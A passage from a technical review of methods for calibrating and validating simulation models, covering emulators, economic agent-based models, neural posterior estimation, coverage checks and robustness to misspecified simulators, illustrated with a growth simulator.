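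After 267 initial evaluations, 245 guided ones reduced the best loss from 1.70 to 1.03. Compared with the starting parameters, the loss fell by 45 percent on the three random paths used in the search, but by only 33 percent on five new paths over the same years, 2015 to 2019. Part of the improvement therefore came from fitting the particular random draws. For 2020 to 2025, which were not used in the calibration, the improvement was 17 percent, and the model missed the contraction of 2020. Like other optimisers, the search gives no measure of uncertainty. If the data or the definition of the loss changes, a new loss surface must be fitted, whereas an emulator of the simulator's outputs could still be used.

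Surrogates can also reduce the number of simulator runs that neural methods need. Zhang, Li and Tang (2026), in *Simulation-Efficient Double-Flow Neural Posterior Estimation for Agent-Based Models*, train one normalising flow to imitate the simulator's summaries and use its output as extra training data for NPE. On a small asset-pricing model, their method matched or improved on ordinary NPE with 90 percent fewer simulator runs. Any error in the surrogate flow carries over into the posterior.

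### Many parameters, and stated errors that are too small

Emulators become less useful as parameters multiply, because untried settings are then far from every run. If the length scale is half of each parameter's range, the outputs at two random settings typically have a correlation of about 0.5 when there are two parameters and about 0.001 when there are twenty. Lamperti and colleagues put the practical limit for Gaussian processes at about a dozen parameters. But the HIV study handled 22, and McKinley, Oakley and colleagues history-matched a larger HIV model with 96 parameters and 50 outputs, using plain linear regression as the emulator. Both rely on simple trends, which can explain much of an output's variation, especially once the first waves have removed the extremes. Lamperti's limit applies more clearly to models whose outputs change abruptly.

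An emulator can also be accurate on average but give misleading uncertainties. *Dynamic Emulation for Bayesian Inverse Problems in Spatiotemporal Mechanistic Models* (2026) reports a test with 100 training runs and 30 artificial data sets. For one parameter, the typical error was about 5 percent of the prior range. The full width of the intervals was only about 6 percent of that range, and they contained the true value 43 percent of the time.

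### Growth models with a take-off point

Accelerating growth violates the kernel's assumptions. In the noise-free growth simulator with s = 0.01, log output in year 100 rises from 1.00 at B = 0 to 1.39 at B = 0.5, 2.56 at B = 0.9 and infinity at B = 1. The two-run emulator from earlier predicts 1.46 at B = 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.31, so the simulator's value is 3.6 standard deviations from the prediction. If the record were 2.56 and the other variances were negligible, history matching would discard B = 0.9, the setting that produced it.

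More runs near B = 0.9 would help there, but they would also lower the estimated length scale, which makes the emulator needlessly uncertain in the flat region. The simulator has no finite output beyond the take-off point, however many runs are added. Random shocks make the take-off point vary between runs, and a single exploding run makes the average useless, as it does for synthetic likelihood. Decision trees can mark the take-off point, but they approximate the steep climb before it with steps and cannot predict a value above the highest one in their training data.

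Emulating a different quantity often works better. The year in which output first reaches 4 is 139 at B = 0, 100 at B = 0.5, 79 at B = 0.9 and 75 at B = 1, with no break at the take-off point. From the first two values, an emulator with the same length scale, a prior mean of 120 years and σ = 50 years predicts year 94 at B = 0.9, with a standard deviation of 31 years. The error is now about half a standard deviation. In a larger simulator, the analyst may have to try several quantities before finding one that varies smoothly. If none does, she can first train a classifier to identify the settings at which output explodes, then fit an emulator only to the others.

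Even a good emulator of the historical period may be useless for the forecast. A history match on output in year 100 keeps every pair of s and B that gives an output of 4 in that year. Without noise, output for these pairs explodes before year 150 when B is above 0.79 and not otherwise. An emulator of output in year 150 would have to represent this abrupt change in the middle of the surviving region. It is safer to use the emulator only for the fit and to use the remaining computing time to run the real simulator forward from a sample of the surviving settings.

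## What fitting economic agent-based models has shown

Among models whose fitting has been tested, economic agent-based models are the most similar to AI growth simulators. They also produce a history from many interacting quantities that nobody observes directly, and analysts usually fit them to a few time series. Researchers have tested whether the fitting methods can recover known parameters from artificial data, and whether the fitted models forecast real economies well. The evidence on recovery is strong for small models, but there is much less evidence on forecasting.

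### Two artificial stock markets

Most of the tests use one of two small market models. In the model that William Brock and Cars Hommes published in 1998, traders choose among several rules for forecasting a share price. Let y(t) be the gap between the price and the share's fundamental value. Rule h predicts a gap of g_h · y + b_h, where g_h is the strength with which it follows the trend and b_h is a constant bias. The next gap is

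y(t+1) = (1/R) · Σ n_h · (g_h · y(t) + b_h) + noise

where R is one plus the interest rate and n_h is the share of traders who use rule h. That share depends on the rule's recent profit, U_h:

n_h = exp(β · U_h) / Σ exp(β · U_k)

The parameter β sets how readily traders switch to a more profitable rule. If there are two rules and their profits differ by 0.05, 62 percent of traders use the more profitable one when β is 10, and nearly all do when β is 120.

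The other is the Franke–Westerhoff model, familiar from work on simulated moments, which has only two groups of traders. In one version, traders switch groups because of herding and mispricing, and in another because of the wealth each strategy has recently earned.

### Recovering known parameters

Platt (2019), in *A Comparison of Economic Agent-Based Model Calibration Methods*, generated data from models with known parameters and measured how far each method's estimates were from those known values. He tested three methods that minimise a distance: the method of simulated moments, a criterion that compares how often short patterns occur in the simulated and observed series, and a criterion that builds a Markov process from the simulated data and scores how well it predicts the observed series.

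The fourth method, which Jakob Grazzini and colleagues proposed in 2017, was Bayesian. At each trial setting, it pools all the simulated values and uses kernel density estimation to smooth them into a density. It then multiplies the density's values at the observed data points to approximate the likelihood. MCMC then produces a posterior, and Platt took the posterior mean as the estimate.

The table gives the straight-line distance between the estimated and true parameters. For the three distance-minimising methods, it shows the better result from two search algorithms. The last column gives the error from choosing the midpoint of each parameter's range.

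| Model | Free parameters | Bayesian | Simulated moments | Pattern criterion | Markov criterion | Midpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple autoregression | 1 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Series with changing volatility | 2 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 1.01 | 0.10 | 0.58 |
| The same, other parameters | 5 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Random walk with a break in volatility | 2 | 0.11 | 1.20 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
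| Brock–Hommes | 2 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Brock–Hommes | 4 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.85 | 0.71 |

The Bayesian method had the lowest error in four of these six tests, and also in a seventh, which involved estimating when a break in a random walk had occurred. The other methods sometimes did worse than the midpoints. In the random walk with a break in volatility, simulated moments put both volatilities at the top of their range because the moments averaged over the calm and turbulent stretches. The pattern criterion scored well on the same test by luck, since its surface was flat around the true values and the other search algorithm ended with an error of 0.79.

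Each test used only one artificial series, so the difference between 0.15 and 0.16 on Brock–Hommes means little. The Bayesian method also has an advantage unrelated to its approximate likelihood. If the data hardly constrain a parameter, the posterior mean under a uniform prior stays near the midpoint of the range, while an optimiser may settle at either end.

Platt then applied the Bayesian method to a simulator of the UK housing market with about 100 parameters, again using artificial data. With four free parameters, the estimates were reasonably close to the truth. With 19, the method estimated 11 to within 15 percent of their range, but five of the other eight estimates were off by more than 35 percent. Guessing the midpoint of each range would have put about six of the 19 within 15 percent, if the true values were spread evenly over their ranges. The fit used only one of the model's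 output series, so more data might have improved it.

Kernel density estimation also ignores the order of the observations. *Bayesian Estimation of Economic Simulation Models Using Neural Networks* (Platt, 2019) accounts for order by training a neural network to predict the distribution of the next value from the previous three. Multiplying the probability densities it predicts for the observed values gives an approximate likelihood. This method had lower error than kernel density estimation in all ten tests, which used series of 1,000 observations from the Brock–Hommes model, the Franke–Westerhoff model and random walks with breaks. On two four-parameter versions of Brock–Hommes, its errors were 0.05 and 0.07, compared with 0.14 and 0.15 for kernel density estimation.

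In one of the random walks, the average step rose from 0.4 to 0.5 partway through the series. The neural method gave a rise from 0.49 to 0.55, but kernel density estimation gave a fall from 0.52 to 0.33. An analyst using kernel density estimation on growth data could therefore mistake acceleration for a slowdown.

Even the better method left some parameters uncertain. In the first Brock–Hommes test, the posterior standard deviation was about 0.01 for each bias but 0.17 and 0.19 for the two trend coefficients. The trend coefficients are less certain because the model multiplies them by the price gap, which is typically about 0.06. Changing a trend coefficient by 0.17 therefore alters a trader's forecast by only 0.01, as much as changing the bias by 0.01.

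The method takes a lot of computation because it needs 100 simulator runs and a newly trained network at every setting the Markov chain visits. A chain that visits 5,000 settings takes half a million runs. With half as many runs per setting, the method still had a lower error than kernel density estimation in the one case Platt tried.

### Comparing whole posteriors

Dyer and colleagues (2024) object to judging Bayesian methods by the distance from the posterior mean to the true parameters. A posterior can have the right mean but the wrong width, and with limited data, even the exact posterior may be centred away from the true values. They therefore compared each method's posterior with the exact one.

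This is possible for the Brock–Hommes model because it has no hidden state. The last three prices determine every rule's profit and share, so the next price follows a normal distribution with a known mean. The exact likelihood is a product of normal densities, as it is for the growth simulator with annual data, so MCMC can sample the exact posterior.

The test used 100 observations and four free parameters. The neural methods used ten rounds of 1,000 runs each, with either summaries learned by an embedding network or ten hand-picked ones, such as the mean, variance and a few autocorrelations. Each score is the Wasserstein distance between a method's posterior draws and draws from the exact posterior.

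| Method | Simulator runs | Distance at β = 120 | Distance at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density estimation | 150,000 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| NPE, learned summaries | 10,000 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| NPE, hand-picked summaries | 10,000 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| NRE, learned summaries | 10,000 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| NRE, hand-picked summaries | 10,000 | 0.30 | 0.29 |

At β = 10, learned summaries halved the distance, while the hand-picked ones did no better than kernel density estimation, though they used a fifteenth of the runs. At β = 120, NPE did better with the hand-picked summaries than with the learned ones. The reduction in runs was much larger in a model of three related prices with unknown average growth rates. There, NPE and NRE came within about 0.1 of the exact posterior with 1,000 runs, while kernel density estimation was 0.36 away after a million.

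The Franke–Westerhoff model has a hidden state because the data contain only returns, not each group's demand or accumulated wealth. Dyer and colleagues therefore had no exact posterior to compare theirs with. They trained both networks on 10,000 runs and checked them on 5,000 artificial data sets with known parameters. The posteriors were close to the right width on average, but they slightly underestimated the parameter for the influence of wealth.

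Two papers from 2026 try to reduce the computation further. Zhang and colleagues' double-flow method saved 90 percent of simulator runs by training partly on imitation summaries. They tested it on two versions of Brock–Hommes, where on average it also took less time than ordinary NPE and came closer to the exact posterior. The imitations add no information about the simulator beyond what the real runs supplied, so the gain must come from training the posterior network more effectively. Zhang and colleagues compared training on real and imitation data mixed together, on imitation data first, and on real data first. The results depended on the order and on the proportion of real runs, and a user would have to choose both without an exact posterior to check against.

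In their other paper, Zhang and colleagues compare four ways of adapting a trained network to a new version of a model. They update the network in rounds, using a limited number of runs from the new version. One strategy adjusts every weight. Another allows only a low-rank change to each weight matrix, which at rank 2 reduces the adjustable numbers for a 50-by-50 matrix from 2,500 to 200. The other two change the weights only in directions that reduce the loss fastest on the new simulations. None of the four was consistently more accurate than the others.

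Both papers rely on models with a computable posterior, since measuring the error of an approximate posterior directly requires the correct one. (The adaptation study also includes the Franke–Westerhoff model, which it checks with artificial data sets, as Dyer and colleagues did.) This makes the comparisons precise, but they are limited evidence of how well the methods would work on a simulator of a whole economy, which has thousands of hidden balance sheets and an exact posterior that nobody knows. The models with a computable likelihood are fast, have few free parameters and don't need simulation-based inference.

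### Do fitted models forecast better?

Recovery tests also assume that the simulator is correct, because it generated the data. Forecasting a real economy tests the simulator and its parameters together. In 2023, Sebastian Poledna and colleagues published the first macroeconomic agent-based model to be tested this way against standard models, a model of the Austrian economy. They took every parameter from data or estimated it from time series, so they tuned none to the model's output. Wiese, Kaszowska-Mojsa and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model*, say the model forecasts as well as statistical and DSGE models. The Bank of Canada extended it to Canada in 2022 as CANVAS, adding price and growth expectations that differ between firms.

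Wiese and colleagues extended the same model with a housing market, more detailed banks and more varied households. They fitted seven parameters, estimating four by NPE and, separately, by NRE, and setting the other three, which are on-off switches, by trying every combination. They calibrated the model to the average growth rates of GDP, prices, household consumption, government consumption and investment from 1990 to early 2013. They then forecast the same five series for 38 countries from 20 starting dates between 2013 and 2017, up to three years ahead. They compared these forecasts with those from Poledna's model, which they ran for all 38 countries, and from a first-order autoregression, AR(1), which predicts each quarter's growth from the previous quarter's.

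The table shows the median error of the AR(1) and the percentage by which each agent-based model reduced it. A negative figure means a larger error.

| Series and horizon | AR(1) error | Poledna's model | New model, NPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, 1 quarter | 0.007 | −3% | 41% |
| GDP, 1 year | 0.010 | −9% | 43% |
| GDP, 3 years | 0.011 | −10% | 62% |
| Inflation, 1 year | 0.012 | 2% | 50% |
| Household consumption, 1 year | 0.011 | −19% | 38% |
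| Investment, 1 year | 0.043 | 28% | 57% |

Poledna's model forecast GDP and household consumption slightly worse than the AR(1) did, but it forecast investment better. The calibrated model beat both on every series and horizon, and NRE gave similar results. Over all series and starting dates together, the calibrated model beat Poledna's model in 33 of the 38 countries.

These are large improvements, but it is hard to tell how much of them came from calibration, because the new model differs from Poledna's in both structure and parameters. Wiese and colleagues also picked the seven parameters that seemed to improve forecasts most. If that choice used data from after 2013, the test was not fully out of sample.

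The three switches control firm-specific growth expectations and firms' own reasons to raise prices. Wiese and colleagues estimated the other four parameters under each of the eight combinations and kept the one that had forecast GDP best up to 2013. In every country, that combination had all three switches off. With the switches off, each firm raises its price in line with a common forecast of producer-price inflation, which the simulator computes from past data. The simulator's success in forecasting inflation may therefore owe more to this statistical forecast than to interactions between agents.

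The scoring also favours models with little randomness, because Wiese and colleagues took the median error of 1,000 simulated paths instead of scoring the average path. If a model is exactly right, each of its simulated paths has, on average, twice the squared error of its mean forecast, because the path and the real outcome contain independent shocks. Removing the shocks from such a model would lower its typical error by about 29 percent without improving its forecast. The published percentages do not show how much of the gain came from this effect.

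The 760 combinations of country and starting date are also far from independent. Three-year forecasts that start one quarter apart cover mostly the same years, and the countries share the same world economy. Medians also give little weight to the worst failures, such as forecasts that ran into the pandemic in 2020. The Bayes factors were less one-sided, with about 65 percent favouring the new model over Poledna's. Wiese and colleagues think their broad prior made this figure too low.

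Mi and colleagues compared the same simulated US economy before and after fitting, which gives a cleaner estimate of what calibration adds. Fitting improved the model only about half as much for later years as for the years used in the fit. They tested one country over one period and did not compare the model with a simple statistical forecast.

### Gradients and starting states

Larger models need faster ways to search for good parameters, and one option is to make the simulator differentiable. An analyst who changed one parameter at a time would need about 101 runs of the housing model to estimate the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter. Automatic differentiation, which is also used to train neural networks, gets all the slopes from one run that takes a few times the usual computation. Wiese and colleagues cite 2023 work that used gradients to calibrate financial agent-based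 models.

The technique requires every step of the simulator to respond smoothly to the parameters. Brock–Hommes meets this condition because the shares of traders change gradually with profits. A model with either-or choices, such as whether to buy a house, does not, which is also why slope-following searches fail when such a model is fitted by simulated moments. Smoothing the choices restores the slope, but the modeller is then fitting a slightly different model. Gradients also become unreliable over long runs of a chaotic model, which Brock–Hommes is at some settings, because a tiny early change has enormous later effects.

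A faster search still leaves the starting state unknown. To forecast from a given quarter, the simulator needs every household's savings and every firm's debts and stocks at that moment. Older macroeconomic models drew these at random because they were meant to imitate a typical economy, not a particular one. Wiese and colleagues build an artificial population from trade tables, household surveys and company accounts, with one agent for every 1,000 real ones. But these sources give only totals and distributions, not details such as which indebted households work for which struggling firms, so many different starting populations fit the same data.

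A Bayesian fit treats the starting state as a further set of unknowns with its own prior. Particle filters can estimate it as new data arrive, but Dyer and colleagues note that the number of particles needed often grows exponentially with the size of the state.

The starting state matters less the faster its effect fades. In the wealth version of Franke–Westerhoff, traders' memory of past profits decays by a factor of 0.987 a day. Only 27 percent of an error in the starting value remains after 100 days and 4 percent after 250, so the error hardly affects a fit to decades of daily returns. A three-year forecast in quarterly steps gives such errors only 12 steps to fade. In the growth simulator with B = 0.5, errors in the starting state grow instead, as do the effects of early shocks.

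## Testing whether a fitted posterior can be trusted

A posterior can be wrong because the algorithm computes it badly or because the simulator does not describe the real process. Bad computation can make the intervals too narrow or put them in the wrong place, even when the simulator is right. Analysts can detect this with artificial data, because they know the true parameters behind every artificial history. Checking whether the simulator describes the real process requires comparing it with the real record, which tests on artificial data do not do.

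### Ranking the true value among the posterior draws

Recovering the true parameter from one artificial data set is weak evidence that a fitted posterior is correct. In the hand-worked normal example, the prior for θ has mean 0 and variance 1, and x is θ plus noise of variance 1. Suppose the true θ is 0 and unusually large noise puts x at 2.1. The correct posterior has mean 1.05 and standard deviation 0.71, so its 80 percent interval excludes the true value. A faulty program that sets both variances to 10 returns the same mean with a standard deviation of 2.24, so its interval contains the true value and the program looks better than the correct one on this data set.

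Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, use an example like this to argue for testing over the whole prior. (Calibration in their title means coverage, not the fitting of parameters.) Their procedure works for any method that produces posterior draws:

1. Draw a true parameter value from the prior.
2. Simulate a data set with it.
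3. Fit that data set exactly as if it were real, and take L draws from the resulting posterior.
4. Count how many of the L draws lie below the true value. This count is the rank, a whole number from 0 to L.
5. Repeat several hundred times and plot a histogram of the ranks, one for each parameter.

If the posterior is correct, the true value and the L draws all come from the same distribution given the data. The true value is then equally likely to land in any of the L + 1 places, and the histogram is flat apart from chance variation. Departures from flatness indicate what is wrong with the posterior. The table gives the expected shares for a normal posterior.

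| Shape of the histogram | Fault | Ranks in the lowest tenth | Ranks in the highest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | none detected | 10% | 10% |
| High at both ends | posterior half as wide as it should be | 26% | 26% |
| High in the middle | posterior twice as wide as it should be | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Sloping down to the right | draws too high by half a standard deviation | 22% | 4% |

Narrow spikes at the two ends can be a harmless effect of sampling with a Markov chain. Neighbouring draws from the chain are similar, so they tend to fall on the same side of the true value. Keeping only every tenth draw, for example, removes most of this effect.

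Talts and colleagues suggest about 20 fits per bar of the histogram. With 400 fits and 20 bars, 99 percent of the bars should each hold between about 10 and 32 fits if the posteriors are correct. A posterior half as wide as it should be would put about 82 fits in each outer bar, far above that range. One that is 10 percent too narrow would put about 28 there, which is within the range, so a test with 400 fits would often miss it.

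An algorithm that ignores the data and returns the prior also passes this test, because the true value and the draws still come from the same distribution and the ranks are uniform. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2023), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, solve this problem by ranking quantities that depend on the data as well as the parameters. They find the likelihood of the data especially useful, but a simulator without a usable likelihood requires a different quantity. In the normal example, θ multiplied by x works. One can also look only at the data sets in which x is positive. The true θ then tends to be positive too, so for an algorithm that returns the prior, 19 percent of the ranks fall in the highest tenth and 1 percent in the lowest.

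This matters for the growth simulator because total growth alone hardly narrows the prior for B. A network that had learned nothing about B would therefore produce almost the right posterior for it and pass the ordinary rank test.

### How often the intervals contain the truth

A coverage test uses the same artificial fits but counts how often an interval contains the true value. *Simulation-Based Calibration*, a page in the manual for the widely used Bayesian program Stan, gives the standard that 80 percent intervals should contain the true parameter 80 percent of the time.

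Suppose the true posterior is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the method gets the mean right but reports a standard deviation of 0.5. Its 90 percent interval then reaches 1.645 × 0.5 = 0.82 on either side of the mean. The true value falls within that distance 59 percent of the time, so the interval misses it about 41 percent of the time instead of 10. With 300 artificial histories, the standard error on 90 percent coverage is 1.7 percentage points, which is small enough to detect this error but too large to distinguish 88 percent from 90.

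Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021), in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, measured coverage on seven problems with up to three parameters each, including a queue, a predator-prey model, a spreading infection and colliding black holes. They gave each method between about 1,000 and 131,000 simulator runs. To estimate coverage, they used at least 5,000 unseen simulations for NPE and NRE networks trained once from the prior, but only 300 for sequential methods and ABC, which need a new fit for every data set. Every method was overconfident on at least one problem. Overconfidence was most common with few simulations and in the methods that need a new fit each time, but it also occurred with large simulation budgets.

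Sequential training can make an early mistake worse. If the first round wrongly excludes some parameter values, later rounds don't simulate them, so the new training data can't correct the error. ABC was sometimes overconfident even when it compared complete data sets, because a loose tolerance can shift the posterior as well as widen it.

Networks trained once also took much less computing time to test. On the common problems, testing one such method took about 200 processor-days, compared with 2,800 for a method that had to retrain for each data set. Hermans and colleagues therefore recommend single-round networks for sensitive applications, although sequential ones are faster to train for a single data set.

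Coverage alone does not make a posterior useful, since an algorithm that returns the prior has perfect coverage. Hermans and colleagues suggest also reporting the information gain, which is the average of

log(posterior density at the true value) − log(prior density at the true value)

In the normal example, the correct posterior scores 0.35 and the prior scores 0. A posterior with the right mean but half the right standard deviation scores −0.46, so it is worse than not fitting the model at all.

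Both measures average over everything the prior can produce, but the analyst cares about one record. If she has kept 100,000 simulated growth histories out of training, about 350 will match both recorded half-century growth rates to within 0.1 percentage points. She can run the trained network on those 350 and count how many of its 90 percent intervals for B contain the true value, which should be about 315.

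### Making overconfident networks more cautious

The simplest remedy is to train an ensemble of, say, five networks on the same simulations from different random starting points and pool their posteriors, so that any disagreement between them widens the combined posterior. In the tests by Hermans and colleagues, ensembles of five always had higher coverage than the average single network, though some were still overconfident. Training each network on a different random resample of the simulations worked less reliably, possibly because each network was trained on fewer distinct runs.

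Another remedy is to relabel the intervals. If a method reports half the correct standard deviation, its 99.9 percent interval covers the true value 90 percent of the time, so the analyst can report that interval as the 90 percent one. This corrects the average width but not an error that varies from one data set to the next.

*Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (Delaunoy, 2024) proposes changes to training, including one called balancing. Balancing began with the classifier in neural ratio estimation, which gives each pair of parameters and data a probability of being matched. For the best possible classifier, the average probability for matched pairs and the average for mismatched pairs add up to 1. Balancing adds a penalty to the loss when the sum differs from 1. Delaunoy extends the idea to other neural methods and finds that balanced methods usually end up either close to the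 right coverage or too cautious.

The other change is to use a Bayesian neural network, which averages over many plausible settings of the network's weights instead of relying on one. It needs no penalty and works with few training runs, so it suits slow simulators.

Delaunoy argues for caution because an interval that is too narrow can lead a scientist to reject a true theory, while one that is too wide only fails to reject a false one. That reasoning is less convincing for forecasts. A needlessly wide interval for B adds explosive futures that the data made improbable, and someone planning for them may waste a lot of money.

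### When the simulator is wrong

Talts and colleagues say that their procedure checks only the computation. A network could have perfect coverage on artificial growth histories even if real growth depended on something the growth equation leaves out.

Fitting methods respond differently to a wrong simulator. With enough data, a likelihood method converges on the parameter values that bring the simulator's distribution closest to the real process, as measured by KL divergence. Chatha, Bu and Zelner (2026), in *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation*, note that a similar result holds for the simplest forms of ABC but that nobody has proved one for neural methods. Neural methods train a network on simulated data, so the network has to extrapolate if the real data look different.

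In the normal example, x has a standard deviation of 1.41 across the training runs. An observation of x = 10 is therefore seven standard deviations from the mean, and a million training runs would probably not include any value above 7. Bayes' rule gives a posterior with mean 5 and standard deviation 0.71 for this observation. The network was not trained on values near x = 10, so it may return a quite different posterior, which need not be any wider than usual.

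Cannon, Ward and Schmon (2022), in *Investigating the Impact of Model Misspecification in Neural Simulation-based Inference*, tested this on three models whose exact posteriors can be computed. They drew 50 data sets from each model and distorted them at four increasing levels. They compared NPE, NLE and NRE with the exact posteriors, and included rejection ABC with 100,000 runs as a baseline.

In the simplest model, the data are 100 draws from a normal distribution with unknown mean θ and a standard deviation of 1, reduced to the sample mean and sample standard deviation. The distortion adds noise to every draw, and noise with a standard deviation of 2 raises the sample standard deviation to about 2.24. The simulator produces sample standard deviations that average about 1 and have a standard deviation of 0.07, so the recorded value is about 17 standard deviations too high. This does not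 affect the exact posterior, because only the sample mean carries information about θ. All three neural methods were still badly wrong, and NPE and NLE put θ in ranges that did not overlap.

Even the exact posterior is overconfident here. It has a standard deviation of 0.1, but the extra noise gives the sample mean a standard error of 0.22, so the 90 percent intervals contain θ only 54 percent of the time. The wrong simulator causes this overconfidence, and a network that extrapolates badly adds further error.

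The second model describes financial returns whose volatility drifts over time. The distortion imitated a market panic by multiplying 16 of 100 returns by 5 at the first level and by 20 at the fourth. The third model is a standard test problem with five parameters and a complicated posterior. As the distortion grew, the neural posteriors became more overconfident, and separately trained networks differed more in their coverage. ABC stayed cautious at every level of distortion on the simplest model and was only slightly overconfident at the highest level on the five-parameter model. On the market model ABC was overconfident, and no method did well at every level. Ensembles and a training method designed to generalise better helped in some cases, but neither prevented every failure.

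*Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (2024) also compares NPE with MCMC. The two posteriors were nearly identical when the simulator was right but differed considerably when it was wrong. The growth simulator with annual output has an exact likelihood, so running MCMC alongside the network is a good way to detect extrapolation.

### Finding out that the simulator is wrong

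The usual tool is a posterior predictive check. The analyst draws parameters from the posterior, runs the simulator once for each draw, and checks where the real record falls among the simulated ones. Suppose she fits the growth simulator to total growth over the century and also has annual data. In the real record, fast years tend to follow slumps, so the correlation between one year's growth and the next year's is −0.3. The simulator's yearly shocks are independent, and in a simulated century of moderate growth this correlation is usually between −0.2 and 0.2. At most a few simulated centuries in a thousand would have a correlation as low as −0.3, which is strong evidence that the equation leaves something out.

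She would have learned little from checking total growth, since she chose the parameters to match it. A good check uses features that were not used in the fit but could affect the forecast. She might accept the missing recoveries in a fifty-year forecast, since they hardly affect fifty-year averages, but not in a forecast for next year.

Ward, Cannon and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Neural Posterior Estimation and Statistical Model Criticism*, point out that a predictive check can fail because of the simulator or because the posterior was badly computed. A badly computed posterior can also make a check pass when it should fail. For example, given x = 10, a network might extrapolate to a posterior centred on 10 when the correct posterior is centred on 5. Simulations from the network's posterior would reproduce the observation, so the check would pass. Simulations from the correct posterior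 have mean 5 and standard deviation 1.22, which puts the observation about four standard deviations from the mean, so the check fails.

Chatha and colleagues avoid the posterior altogether. Their method, neural evidence estimation, trains a normalising flow on simulated data sets alone, so that it returns the evidence p(x), the density the whole model gives to a data set before any fitting. The test statistic is

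p-value = share of simulated data sets whose estimated evidence is lower than that of the real data

In the normal example, the p-value is 0.03 for x = 3 and about 10⁻¹² for x = 10. Before relying on the flow, the analyst checks that a classifier cannot distinguish the flow's output from real simulations.

Dividing one model's evidence by another's also gives their Bayes factor. Chatha and colleagues showed on artificial epidemics that the method could identify a wrong transmission model. They then used it to compare several theories of reinfection on data from a historic influenza epidemic with multiple waves.

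This test depends on the prior as well as the simulator. If the prior standard deviation for θ were 5 instead of 1, x = 10 would have a p-value of 0.05. The growth simulator with its broad prior can produce anything from stagnation to explosion, so most records of total growth would pass.

### Fitting a simulator that is known to be wrong

Ward and colleagues' robust version of NPE allows some of the summaries to be wrong. They first rescale every summary to have a standard deviation of 1 across the simulations. Each summary then has a prior probability of one half of being reliable, in which case the recorded value must agree with the simulator to within about 0.01. Otherwise the error follows a Cauchy distribution with scale 0.25, which allows very large errors. The method has four steps:

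1. Train an NPE network on simulations as usual.
2. Train a second flow to give the density of the simulated summaries.
3. Use MCMC to draw "denoised" summaries, which are plausible both as simulator output and as the source of the recorded values.
4. Feed each denoised set to the NPE network and pool the posterior draws.

Step 3 also gives a probability that each summary is misspecified.

With x = 10 in the normal example, the method gives a probability of nearly 1 that x is wrong. The denoised values are close to ordinary simulator output, and the final posterior has a mean of about 0.2 and a standard deviation of about 1. That is almost the prior, because the method has discarded the only observation. Bayes' rule treats the same observation as correct and gives θ a posterior mean of 5. Which answer is better depends on whether the analyst trusts the measurement more than her prior and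 simulator, which she has to judge herself.

The method works better when some summaries are reliable. Ward and colleagues tested it on four problems, with 50,000 simulations and 1,000 distorted data sets for each. In one, an epidemic simulator did not account for 5 percent of weekend cases being counted on Monday. The method found most of the six summaries reliable but flagged the correlation between successive days, which a reporting delay would affect. Its posterior was also much narrower than that of ordinary NPE, so the gain did not come from wider intervals. In another, the simulator left out the death of cells in the core of a tumour, and the method flagged the number of cancer cells. When they added noise to all ten summaries of a third problem, the method could not identify which ones were causing the mismatch.

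On all four problems, the robust method had better coverage than ordinary NPE and usually gave the true parameters more probability. Adding the same random errors to the training simulations worked almost as well, but it does not identify the faulty summaries. *Misspecification-robust Sequential Neural Likelihood for Simulation-based Inference* (2023) presents a similar method for NLE that also detects and corrects errors in the summaries.

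Four methods from 2026 take the idea further or replace it.

Kelly, Frazier and colleagues (2026), in *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators*, start with a rough ABC run and then train the robust network mainly on simulations near the real data. ABC suits this first step because it moves towards the closest parameter setting even when none is right. As an alternative to ABC that needs no tolerance, they train random forests to predict the parameters and give more weight to simulations that end up in the same branches as the real data. The first step also removes useless runs, such as the 99.98 percent of prior draws that gave at least one undefined summary in a brain-cell model they cite. On two artificial problems and one real one, the combination was more accurate and had better coverage than standard methods.

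Khoo, Prangle and colleagues (2026), in *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation*, keep the trained network unchanged but adjust the summary statistics it receives. They search for the summary values whose typical data best match the full set of observations, using a distance that limits the influence of any outlier. Suppose 90 of 100 observations centre on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and faulty instruments record the other 10 as 20. The sample mean is about 2 and the standard deviation about 6, but the search would return a mean near 0 and a standard deviation near 1, so the network's posterior would reflect the 90 good observations. Khoo and colleagues report large gains over earlier robust methods with little extra computation.

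Bharti, Dellaporta and colleagues (2026), in *Amortised and provably-robust simulation-based inference*, use generalised Bayesian inference, which replaces the log-likelihood with another measure of misfit:

posterior ∝ prior × exp(−β · n · average loss)

Here n is the number of observations and β, which is unrelated to the growth parameter B, sets how much weight the data get relative to the prior. They train a network to approximate the likelihood, as in NLE, but then use a loss that compares the slopes of log densities and gives outliers little weight. They prove that outliers can have only a limited effect on the result, the first such guarantee for a network that needs no retraining for new data. In an example with 10 percent outliers, ordinary NLE gave badly wrong estimates of the scale and skewness of a distribution, while the new posterior stayed centred on the true values. One version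 needs no MCMC because its posterior is a normal distribution with a known formula.

Khoo's and Bharti's methods both assume many independent observations, a few of which are corrupted. A single economic history fits neither assumption, because its years depend on one another and the main worry is that the growth equation is wrong for all of them.

*MA-SBI* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) corrects the data using outside information, such as text describing the conditions under which they were collected. On four of five benchmarks, this nearly removed the effect of the wrong simulator. On the fifth, the epidemic with delayed weekend reports, a rival method called RoPE did better, but RoPE needs real cases with known parameters. *MA-SBI* avoids that requirement by learning from real observations paired with simulator runs under the same conditions. Economic history can supply few,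 if any, training pairs of either kind.

### A term for what the simulator leaves out

Kennedy and O'Hagan's 2001 method for calibrating computer models includes the error of the simulator explicitly. In a simple form,

record(t) = simulator(t, θ) + δ(t) + measurement error

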